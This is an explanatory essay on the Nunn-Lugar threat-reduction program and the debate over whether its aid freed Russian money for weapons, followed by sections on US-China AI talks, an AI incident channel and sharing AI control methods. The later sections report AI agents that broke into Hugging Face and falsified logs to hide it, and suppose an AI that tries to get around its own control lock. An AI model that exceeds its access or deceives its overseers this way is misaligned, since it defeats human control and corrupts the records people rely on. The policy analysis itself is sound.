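There is no agreed total for Nunn-Lugar spending because several departments ran related programs. Congress appropriated $3.5 billion for the Defense Department's program from 1992 to 2000, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General. That averaged just over 0.1 percent of the defense budget. By 2005, Congress had authorized more than $5 billion for the program. The Energy Department received about $6.4 billion more between 1993 and 2014 to protect nuclear material and detect smuggling, including some for work in other countries. These sums total more than $11 billion, excluding the Defense Department's spending after 2005 and the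 State Department's programs.

### Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

In 1991 Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined. Kazakhstan had about 1,400 and Belarus fewer than 100. Russian officers still controlled the launch codes, but each new government could have tried to take over the weapons.

By 1994 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, partly because the United States promised to help with the cost. The last warheads left Kazakhstan for Russia in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November. Contractors then destroyed silos and bombers in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Belarus needed much less of this work because its missiles were on trucks that Russian troops could drive away.

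American money probably mattered most in Ukraine, where parliament was divided and the government could not afford to dismantle its missiles. But in return for its warheads, Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations and assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain. Ukrainian leaders might have refused the deal without the money, but it would hardly have been enough on its own. Russia broke its assurance when it seized Crimea in 2014.

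### What would have happened anyway?

The official tallies count everything the program helped with, including work that Russia would have done without it. The clearest example is the withdrawal of short-range warheads from the other republics to Russia, which Moscow had completed by May 1992, a month before it signed the umbrella agreement.

Russia would also have retired many of the missiles without the program. The 1991 START treaty required Russia to cut its long-range forces, and many of its missiles were near the end of their service lives. When Russia asked for help with surplus rocket fuel in 1993, it was already destroying the missiles to comply with arms control agreements. The program made the work faster and safer, and helped Russia meet the treaty's December 2001 deadline. Without American equipment, Russia would probably have taken the missiles out of service but left more of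 them, and more of the old submarines, to decay.

The work on chemical weapons and on guarding nuclear material probably depended more on outside help. Russia had promised to destroy 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons but argued that it could not afford to. The American-financed plant at Shchuch'ye, which opened in March 2009, destroyed about 5,450 tons of nerve agent.

The effect on warhead theft is harder to judge. No one has ever confirmed the theft of a Soviet warhead, even from the years before most of the new alarms were in place, so the 12th Main Directorate may have been guarding its warheads well enough all along. American officials could not know this in 1992, and paying for protection against a disaster can be sensible even if it turns out to have been unlikely.

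Nunn-Lugar started slowly but had achieved much more after 20 years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, complained in the early years that the program had "done relatively little", which was fair at the time.

### The plant with no fuel

The program's most embarrassing failure was a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Russia needed to get rid of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel drained from its missiles, and said its storage tanks were full. In April 1995 the United States hired Thiokol to build a plant that would turn 30,000 metric tons of heptyl into industrial solvent.

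The plant was ready for testing in January 2002. That month, Russian space officials mentioned informally that hardly any fuel was left to process. They had used the rest to launch commercial satellites.

Russian officials had warned the Americans in December 1992 that they planned to use some of the fuel for space launches, though they expected to need only 3,000 tons. Nine months later the United States itself signed an agreement that let Russia sell launches to foreign customers. By Steensma's account, Russia launched 102 heptyl-fueled rockets between January 1995 and June 2002, using about 12,500 tons. Engine tests used additional fuel. The Defense Department's lists of project risks never included the possibility that Russia would use the fuel for something else.

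The agreement did not require Russia to supply any heptyl, and American inspectors had no right to measure what was in the tanks. They could examine the containers that the United States had provided, but they lacked the equipment to check the contents safely, so they only compared serial numbers and noted each container's condition. They did not audit the containers after June 1999.

When the Defense Department demanded an explanation, a Russian official replied in May 2002 that the situation had kept changing and that telling the Americans would have harmed Russia's plans for eliminating its missiles. The plant and related costs had come to about $94 million. In February 2003 the department decided to dismantle the plant and salvage what it could.

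The money was wasted, but the fuel did not go back into missiles aimed at the United States. Russia had found a use for it that cost less than destroying it and also earned money. The United States had paid for a way to destroy the fuel without a reliable way to check whether it still needed to be destroyed.

A month earlier, another project had failed, a plant to destroy solid-fuel rocket motors that the Defense Department had spent almost $100 million designing. Residents of Perm opposed the plant, so officials moved the site to Votkinsk in 1998, where people also protested. In July 2002 the Russian space agency promised that the land would be available by September, but in January 2003 the regional government refused the permit. The space agency did not control the land it had promised, and the written agreement did not make anyone in Russia responsible for obtaining it.

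GAO also blamed the Defense Department, which had left key oversight posts vacant from 1998 to 2003. The department then filled them and divided projects into phases, so that managers could stop a project before it used up its budget. It also wrote down what each government had to do and set deadlines. A project to destroy Russia's SS-24 missiles, for example, had a target date of March 2008 and a latest acceptable date of August 2008. In 2004 the department halted new construction at Shchuch'ye for three months until Russian officials stopped demanding unnecessary changes to a boiler house.

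### The quarrel over access

The two countries disagreed about how much the Americans were entitled to see, and better management could not resolve that. At Mayak in the Urals, the United States built a heavily protected store for plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads, finished in December 2003 at a cost of about $335 million. The United States wanted to confirm that the material came from weapons and would not be used in new ones. Russia said it supported openness, but after more than ten years of talks it had not signed an agreement letting Americans monitor the loading. Russia began filling the store in July 2006.

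Russia was even more guarded about its biological weapons complex. It never gave a complete account of the sites and people involved, and it kept Americans out of some laboratories. This limited what the program could do about biological weapons.

American officials needed access because defense contracting rules required them to confirm that recipients were using the equipment properly. Russian officials saw the arrangement as unequal, since Americans inspected Russian military sites but the program gave Russians no similar access to American ones. They had accepted this when they needed the money. In that sense the program had bought a degree of openness that neither side would have considered in 1971, but only while Russia was poor.

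### How it ended

In mid-2012 the United States sent Russia a draft extension of the umbrella agreement that kept most of the original terms. By then Russia could pay for much of the work itself, and in October it said it was ready to let the agreement lapse. The agreement expired in June 2013.

The two governments replaced it that month with a narrower protocol to an agreement that European countries already used for nuclear cleanup in Russia. The protocol covered the security of nuclear material, the conversion of research reactors to safer fuel and the dismantling of nuclear submarines. The Russian Defense Ministry would not take part, so joint work on destroying missiles and protecting warheads stopped. Joint work on chemical weapons also ended. Much of this work was nearly complete, so the loss was smaller than it looked.

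The US Energy Department expected to keep working with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Russia's seizure of Crimea in early 2014 made this cooperation harder to defend in Washington, and the House of Representatives voted to cut off funds until Russian forces left Ukraine. The final law dropped that condition. Late that year, Russia announced it would no longer accept American help securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. Congress then barred the Energy Department's nonproliferation program from funding new work in Russia in fiscal 2016, unless the energy secretary granted a waiver.

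The Defense Department still runs a Cooperative Threat Reduction program, but mainly in other parts of the world. It has helped destroy chemical weapons from Albania, Libya and Syria, and by 2016 nearly 60 percent of its budget request was for work on dangerous diseases. The joint work on Russian missiles and warheads has not resumed. In October 2025 Russia formally withdrew from a 2000 agreement that required each country to dispose of 34 tons of weapons plutonium. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The older arrangements for exchanging messages have lasted longer than the joint work on weapons.

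## Did Nunn-Lugar money free Russian money for new weapons?

While American contractors were cutting up old Soviet missiles, Russia was building new ones, and critics in Congress concluded that the United States was helping to pay for both. Their argument depends on fungibility, the degree to which aid for one purpose frees the recipient's own money for another. For example, a student whose parents pay the rent can spend more of their own money on beer.

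### The critics' case

In 1991, before the program existed, some opponents argued that aid would let the Soviet Union shift its own resources from guarding and dismantling old weapons to building new ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

The House of Representatives debated this question on May 15, 1996. Gerald Solomon, a New York Republican, wanted to withhold further money from Russia and Belarus until the president certified that Russia had met ten conditions. He said Russia had found $5 billion for the war in Chechnya and $2 billion for advanced submarines, so it could find the $200 million that Washington was allotting to it. "If we are giving them this money, it is freeing up other money," he argued (Congressional Record, 1996). Duncan Hunter of California said Russia was improving its SS-25 missile and digging an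 underground complex at Yamantau Mountain that was larger than the District of Columbia.

Rich Kelly made the same case in a 1996 paper for the Cato Institute. He wrote that the program had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed resources for Chechnya and modernization. But he also complained that the program had done very little, which he thought might be a blessing because it had not had the chance to do much harm. These claims are hard to reconcile, since unspent money could not have relieved the Russian budget. After three years the United States had spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had provided, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*.

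The argument is stronger for later years, when the money was flowing, and strongest for missiles that Russia had to destroy under the START I treaty. A government that must do a job has to pay for it if nobody else does, so help with that job is almost as useful as cash. On this view, the United States paid to destroy missiles that Russia had promised to scrap and no longer wanted, and Russia spent the savings on new ones. Donald Rumsfeld said something similar in January 2001, at his confirmation hearing for secretary of defense. He thought Russia should not ask for more dismantlement money while it was still building new weapons.

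### How much money can aid free?

Aid can free only money that the recipient would otherwise have spent on the same task. The amount freed cannot exceed the aid itself or what the recipient would have spent without it, whichever is smaller. When the donor pays the whole cost, the aid frees all the money the recipient would have spent.

Suppose three jobs cost $100 million each and the United States pays for all of them. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are invented. The last column assumes that a fifth of any freed money goes to new weapons.

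| Job | Russia would have spent | Money freed | Extra work done | Added to new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles before a treaty deadline | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Guarding warhead stores | 40 | 40 | 60 | 8 |
| Destroying nerve agent | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 140 | 140 | 160 | 28 |

In this example, $300 million of aid buys $160 million of work that Russia would have left undone and adds $28 million to its spending on new weapons. The whole $300 million would have gone to new weapons, as critics often suggested, only if Russia had been ready to pay for all three jobs itself and then spent every dollar it saved on weapons. In the 1990s the Russian government also owed back wages and pensions, so it had other uses for any savings.

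The savings to Russia also depend on Russian prices. If a Russian firm could have done for $30 million what an American contractor did for $100 million, Russia saved at most $30 million. A donor can reduce the savings further by making the recipient contribute. Congress did this in the defense law for fiscal 1998, which withheld money for destroying weapons under the START II treaty until Russia agreed to share the costs. From fiscal 2002, Congress also made aid for destroying chemical weapons conditional on Russia committing at least $25 million a year of its own money.

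Nunn-Lugar aid could free Russian money even when the aid was paid to American firms. If the Russian Defense Ministry would have bought a crane anyway, a free crane from America saved it the price of one. Aid in kind frees less money than cash only when it supplies something the recipient would not have bought, or would have bought more cheaply. Ronald Dellums, the senior Democrat on the House committee, gave Solomon's side a common reply to the critics, which was that the money went to American firms that did the dismantling. This was largely true, and it is a good answer to worries about theft, but it does not show that the aid freed no Russian money.

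### Which jobs would Russia have paid for?

The critics' case is strongest for the destruction of long-range missiles, submarines and bombers in Russia. Russia had already eliminated many of these weapons before much American help arrived, and the Clinton administration did not dispute that Russia could probably have met the START I limits on its own.

By May 2003 the United States had spent $686 million on this work in Russia, or roughly $70 million a year over ten years. If Russia would otherwise have spent all of that itself, and it put all the savings into new weapons, it would have had an extra $70 million a year for them. That is small compared with the $2 billion that Solomon quoted for submarines, but it was not trivial for the Russian military. After the ruble collapsed in 1998, Russia's official defense budget was worth only around $4 billion at market exchange rates, and $70 million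 is nearly 2 percent of that.

The true figure was probably lower, because some of the work was work Russia would not otherwise have paid for. Supporters of the program argued that without American help, Russia would have kept modernizing its arsenal and skipped the safe elimination of its older weapons. Keeping an old missile in storage costs very little until its fuel tanks leak.

Other projects freed less Russian money. By May 2003 the United States had spent $240 million on destroying Russian chemical weapons, and Russia was slow to pay for this work itself. About a quarter of the program's spending up to then, some $740 million, went to Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Both countries were giving up their nuclear weapons and had none to modernize, and Solomon's amendment did not apply to them.

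Solomon also confused what Russia could afford with what it would have chosen to do. A country that can pay for a job may still neglect it, and then aid for that job frees no money for other uses. Two years after Solomon's speech, the House National Security Committee said it worried about whether Russia was willing to eliminate weapons without American assistance. The committee meant this as a criticism, but if Russia was unwilling, the aid paid for destruction that would not otherwise have happened.

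### The condition on modernization

Congress had tried to deal with the problem in the law. The president had to certify six commitments each year, and the one on modernization ruled out only programs beyond "legitimate defense requirements" (U.S. Code, *Authority for programs to facilitate cooperative threat reduction*). The law did not define those requirements, so it set no clear limit on modernization.

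Bellona (2002) reported that the Clinton administration certified Russia every year. It had to defend this against critics who pointed to Yamantau and the SS-27, the successor to the SS-25 missile. Officials said the underground complex at Yamantau seemed misplaced during an economic crisis, but they did not consider it a threat. They were more positive about the SS-27 because it carried a single warhead. The United States had long wanted Moscow to adopt single-warhead missiles in place of its large multiple-warhead ones, which are better suited to a surprise first strike.

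That answer was sensible in the 1990s, but it is much less convincing now. START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, never took effect, and around 2010 Russia deployed a version of the SS-27 that carries more than one.

Defenders also pointed out that START I limited Russia's forces, so Russia could use any savings to modernize them but not to expand them beyond what the treaty allowed. But by the treaty's deadline in December 2001, Russia's arsenal was already below the limit of 6,000 warheads and still shrinking, so Russia had room for more new missiles if it could pay for them.

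Some members of Congress wanted stricter rules. In 1995 the House voted 244 to 180 to cut off the aid unless the president could certify that Russia had no offensive biological weapons program, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. House Passes Provisional Russia Aid Cut*. Others wanted to require the president to certify that Russia had stopped all nuclear modernization, not just modernization he thought excessive. Congress usually preferred wording that let the president continue the program, and Solomon's ten conditions did not become law.

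Apparently no president ever refused to certify a country because of military modernization. The Clinton administration withdrew certification from Belarus for fiscal 1998 over human rights. The George W. Bush administration refused to certify Russia in 2002 over chemical and biological weapons, although it had the same information as the Clinton administration.

The 2002 refusal showed how awkward the rule was to use. Without certification, about a third of the Pentagon's threat reduction work had to stop, by Bellona's account. The Carnegie Endowment (2002) noted that the rule did not cover the Energy Department's work on securing nuclear material. It therefore could not have prevented Russia from saving money there. On August 7, President Bush signed a temporary waiver that released more than $300 million, according to *Bush Signs Waiver, Freeing Threat Reduction Funding* (Boyd 2002). That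 left less than two months to spend the money before the fiscal year ended. Congress then granted a three-year waiver (Kucia 2002, *Congress Gives Bush Three-Year Waiver for Threat Reduction*). It later made the waiver authority permanent, and the 2007–2008 Congress abolished the certification requirement.

The threat to withhold aid was always weak. The program, at about $400 million a year for all recipients combined, was too small to change what Russia thought it needed for its defense. If Russia had refused to give up the SS-27, withholding aid would have left in place the older missiles, which the United States feared more.

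### Paying weapons scientists

Aid could also support Russian weapons through the people it paid. The United States and other governments financed the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave grants for civilian research to scientists who had worked on weapons. The donors feared that unpaid specialists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or Libya.

In 1995 GAO reported that some of the scientists with grants "may also continue to be employed by institutes engaged in weapons work". Critics soon overstated this finding. In *The Defense Budget for Defense*, a Heritage Foundation article, Spring (1995) argued for spending the money on B-2 bombers and wrote that GAO alleged that people and institutions creating new weapons of mass destruction had used Nunn-Lugar money. He added that the charge still had to be proved. GAO had found that some recipients might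 have two jobs, which is weaker evidence than finding that a grant had paid for weapons work.

The State Department replied that the grants were supposed to supplement the scientists' other income, and that it could be sure nobody was using them for defense work. Even if it was right about how the scientists spent the hours the grants paid for, the grants may have helped the weapons institutes keep their staff. A physicist whose institute had not paid him for months might have left to work in a bank. With a grant he could afford to stay, and the institute kept an experienced designer whom it could not have paid enough by itself. He might also have left for Iran, and a grant that prevented this would also have kept him available to the Russian weapons program.

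In 1999 GAO examined a separate Energy Department program, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which sought commercial work for weapons scientists. Russian institutes had received only about a third of the money, and taxes and fees took part of that before it reached the scientists. Program officials did not always know how many scientists they were paying. The small share that reached the institutes and scientists limited both how much the program could have subsidized Russian weapons and how much good it could have done.

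GAO reviewed the program again in 2007 and found stronger evidence for the critics' case. More than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at several institutes in Russia and Ukraine said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Russia's economy had recovered by then, so the original concern about impoverished experts was harder to defend.

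The best evidence that grants did some good is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, published by Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go. The survey measured only what scientists said they might do, and people who win foreign grants may differ from those who don't. Still, it suggests that the grants made scientists less likely to take their skills to such countries, as intended, whatever else the grants paid for.

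### Can anyone test the claim?

Economists test whether aid is fungible by tracking how governments' spending from their own revenue changes as aid for a particular purpose rises and falls. If an extra dollar of aid for schools raises total spending on schools by a dollar, the aid has freed no money for other uses. If the total rises by only 30 cents, the government has moved 70 cents of its own money elsewhere.

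The results differ from country to country. Howard Pack and Janet Rothenberg Pack found in 1990 that aid to Indonesia mostly went where donors intended, but their 1993 study found that much of the aid to the Dominican Republic was diverted. In a 1998 study of several developing countries, Tarhan Feyzioglu, Vinaya Swaroop and Min Zhu found that governments cut their own spending on agriculture, education or energy when they received loans for those fields, but did not do the same with loans for transport and communications.

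A 2007 study of Vietnam by Dominique van de Walle and Ren Mu is closer to the Russian case. Donors paid to repair rural roads. Districts repaired fewer roads than the aid should have covered but built more new ones, so the money stayed in the road budget. If Russian ministries behaved the same way, money the Defense Ministry saved on scrapping missiles would have stayed in the ministry, where it was more likely to be spent on new missiles than on pensions. The share spent on weapons could then be well above the fifth assumed in the example.

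Nobody has been able to run such a test on Nunn-Lugar. It would require yearly figures for what Russia itself spent on dismantling and guarding weapons, and much of that budget was secret. The program also began as the Soviet economy was collapsing, so a fall in Russian spending could have had many causes.

Interruptions in the aid are weak evidence of what Russia would have spent without it. Congress refused to fund construction of the chemical weapons destruction plant at Shchuch'ye in fiscal 2000 and 2001, but any rise in Russian spending around that time would be hard to interpret, because Russia had to spend more to get the American funding restored. The 2002 freeze on new contracts lasted only months. By the time the joint work on missiles ended in 2013, most of it was complete and Russia was much richer.

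The pace of Russian modernization is indirect evidence of how much American aid helped pay for new weapons. In the late 1990s Russia deployed only about ten SS-27s a year. It began building the first of its new class of missile submarines in 1996, the year of Solomon's speech, but did not put it into service until 2013. Modernization sped up after oil revenue had grown, while American spending on destroying Russian missiles was declining. The aid is therefore very unlikely to have been a major source of money for the new weapons, but it could still have had a smaller effect, because without it Russia might have built even fewer.

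The critics were therefore probably right that some of the aid replaced money Russia would have spent itself, especially on destroying missiles covered by START I, but wrong about how much this mattered. We still don't know what Russian officials would have done without the program, and they may not have known themselves. Such plans could change quickly, as when Russia used its surplus rocket fuel for space launches and left an American-built disposal plant idle.

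Whether the aid was worth some diversion depends on how dangerous the unguarded weapons were. Suppose that a stolen warhead exploding in a city would do $1 trillion of damage, and that each dollar freed for Russian weapons did a dollar of harm to the United States. Then $70 million a year of diversion would have been worth accepting if the program lowered the yearly chance of such an explosion by about 1 in 14,000. If we also count the program's cost of about $400 million a year, the reduction would have to be about 1 in 2,000. Many people who worried about Russian depots in the 1990s would have thought that plausible, but nobody has measured the risk with or without the program.

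## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up an incident channel and, in general terms, to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions. They had signed no treaty on AI, and neither had announced that the channel was working. Neither government is known to have given the other any AI control methods. The United States paid Russia to secure Russian warheads, but it has no similar program for Chinese AI.

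### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, according to *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but issued no joint statement. Afterwards, the American government said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The Biden administration held no second round of talks.

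Biden and Xi made more progress on a narrower subject in Lima on November 16, 2024. Both governments reported that the two leaders affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much, since neither country had said it wanted a computer to launch its missiles. Soviet leaders had reached a similar view on their own when they rejected an automatic version of Perimeter. The 2024 statement does not cover software that detects an attack or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to act on a computer's warning would still make the decision, but might have little basis for doubting the warning.

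President Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea of AI talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced it when Geopolitechs published *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official AI talks.

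### Two texts from one summit

On September 20, 2026, a few days before Xi arrived at the White House, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, which Beijing had long wanted to reopen. Chinese officials did not say that day whether they accepted the proposal.

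The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American version of the agreement appeared on September 25 in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version appeared a day later in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both texts include the dialogue and the channel.

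The fact sheet and the Chinese text give the dialogue different names. The fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and places the next exchange in November. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

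The two governments have promised to report incidents without agreeing on a name for the technology involved, and that disagreement could affect the channel. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses humans at nearly everything, and by that definition no accident so far would count as an "SI incident". The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so it probably means something broader.

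The Chinese text also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It lists this separately from the AI channel.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

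Exchanging test methods would go further than the September texts, which mention only an exchange of views. Some test methods could also help a rival build better models. Bessent gave no start date for the alert channel and did not explain how officials would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. They announced no major breakthrough, though China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

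The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which was the most specific result of the meeting. No written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the understanding from Bessent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second probably would not. Bessent did not say what counts as involvement. An officer who approves 50 computer-generated targets in an hour is involved in every strike but may not have examined any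 of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must remain with people.

As of November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). It is unclear whether the new dialogue held a formal session in November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

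| Date | What the two sides agreed | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | To start government talks on AI | Announcements by both governments |
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting |
| May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | Separate American and Chinese texts |
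| November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's interview; the Chinese account has only Xi's general remark |

### What would a working channel need?

The annex to the 1963 hotline agreement covered details down to spare parts, but the September texts do not specify which incidents count, how serious they must be, who contacts whom or what the sender must disclose.

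The two governments first need to define an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told VOA that incidents could be either accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research, or deliberate attacks using AI. A government is very unlikely to report an attack it ordered. But it might want to warn a rival about an attack by criminals on its own territory, so that the rival does not blame the government. A definition limited to accidents would exclude such attacks.

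Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. VOA mentions two recent examples. In one, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would cover the first case, because Hugging Face is an American company, but apparently not the second, because the portal was Australian.

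The governments also need a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, although Chinese officials would surely want to know about agents that hide what they have done. If the threshold is too low, officials might receive so many notices that they stop reading them carefully, but if it is too high, the warning might come only after the damage.

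Two levels of communication, as in the nuclear arrangements, could get around this problem. The risk reduction centers handle routine notices, and the hotline is for leaders. An AI channel could likewise send most reports to a technical office and only the most serious to the presidents. Sisson says communication should reach the leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

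The channel also needs people to answer it, and Triolo expects this to require dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Finance and trade officials led the September talks, and they are probably not the right people to interpret an AI agent's logs in an emergency. Chinese officials did not take American calls in the crises of 2001 and 2023, so named contacts alone would not guarantee a reply. Regular test messages, like those on the Moscow line, would at least show that the staff were in place.

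The fourth need has no close nuclear precedent, because Soviet and American missiles belonged to governments, while private companies run most of the leading AI systems. Triolo says that both countries would first have to require major companies to report serious incidents at home. Even then, a company may be slow to understand what has happened. OpenAI reported in August that the Hugging Face attack took place on July 11–13, but that it did not discover until July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office. That may be fast enough for a regulator, but a government trying to stop a spreading cyberattack would need to know within hours.

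Companies will also worry about what happens to the information. A useful warning might include details of the software flaw an agent had exploited. The other country could use them to fix the flaw, but its intelligence services could also exploit the same flaw elsewhere. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect such details.

### Rules for autonomous machines

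An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American specialists in military technology, suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set expectations for how these systems behave near one another and give governments a way to discuss incidents when they occur.

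Some of the naval rules would be easy to adapt to crewless ships. Engineers could program the ships to stay well clear of aircraft carriers and answer standard signals. If a yearly review found a problem, a software update might correct it across a whole fleet, whereas admirals in the 1970s had to change the habits of hundreds of captains.

A violation by a crewless boat would be harder to interpret than one by a crewed ship. When Soviet destroyers got in the way of the *Hornet* in 1967, nobody doubted that their captains meant to do it. A crewless boat that did the same might be following orders or might have faulty software. A government could use such boats to harass a rival and blame the software. Regular meetings would make that excuse harder to repeat, especially if the incidents kept happening near the same disputed reef.

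The naval model fits AI agents on the internet less well. Crews in 1972 could see and film a dangerous maneuver, but an intrusion may leave only logs, which the Hugging Face agents tried to falsify. Most of the systems involved would also belong to companies, which an agreement between navies would not bind.

*America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) proposed a broader deal between Washington and Beijing, with commitments that each side could verify, probably by tracking the use of computing power. It cited the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment on nuclear tests as an example. It also called for Washington to assure Beijing that the United States did not intend to use AI to destabilize Communist Party rule, because a party that feared for its survival might cut corners on safety. The September agreement contains neither verification measures nor this assurance.

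### What each government wants

Trump wants to warn China about accidents without helping it catch up. According to VOA, he has made clear that he does not want the United States to share its technological lead. Before the September summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that "we have to watch it". An incident channel is compatible with these positions, but the exchange on testing that Bessent described is harder to reconcile with them, unless officials can find methods that reveal little about US technology.

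Xi has spoken more consistently about human control, and his government says the two countries should promote AI's development as well as improve its governance. Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious in July. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and predicted tighter American controls on Chinese AI. People who see the talks that way would probably take an American call to slow down as a trick to keep China behind. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Beijing objected, but the meeting went ahead.

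### How much could the channel lead to?

The analysts VOA quoted generally saw some value in the channel or the dialogue but disagreed about how much further the two governments could go. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a council panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more.

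The 1972 naval agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union served as the model for their wider military accord of 1989, which gives Sisson's view some support, although the second agreement took 17 years to follow. American and Chinese officers have held maritime talks since 1998 without settling the legal dispute behind most of their confrontations, which fits McGuire's view better.

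The two governments could get some idea of whether the channel would work by exchanging information about recent incidents. Some experts told VOA that such an exchange would be enough to make a first meeting a success. Washington could start with a short official account of the Hugging Face break-in, which would reveal little because much of the story is already public. Beijing's response would show whether anyone there is responsible for reading such messages and has the authority to reply.

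## Which AI control methods could be shared without giving away capability?

An incident channel would let Washington warn Beijing that an AI system had escaped its operators' control, but it would not help either government prevent the escape. In 2021 Jason Matheny and the US National Security Commission on AI called for a "permissive action link for AI". Matheny was one of the commissioners, according to CSET's *AI war games and the challenge of China*. The original permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, was easy to share because the Soviets could learn its principle from a speech without learning how to build a better bomb. A similar lock for AI would let the United States make Chinese systems safer without making them more capable.

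Such a lock would have to stop a powerful AI system from running, or from taking certain dangerous actions, unless the people legitimately in charge had approved. It would also have to let the system work when they did, or nobody would install it. It would have to hold against an outsider who stole the system, an employee who misused it, and the system itself. The designers of nuclear locks worried about thieves and disloyal officers, but they didn't have to worry about the warhead trying to get around its lock. An AI agent might try to do this, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

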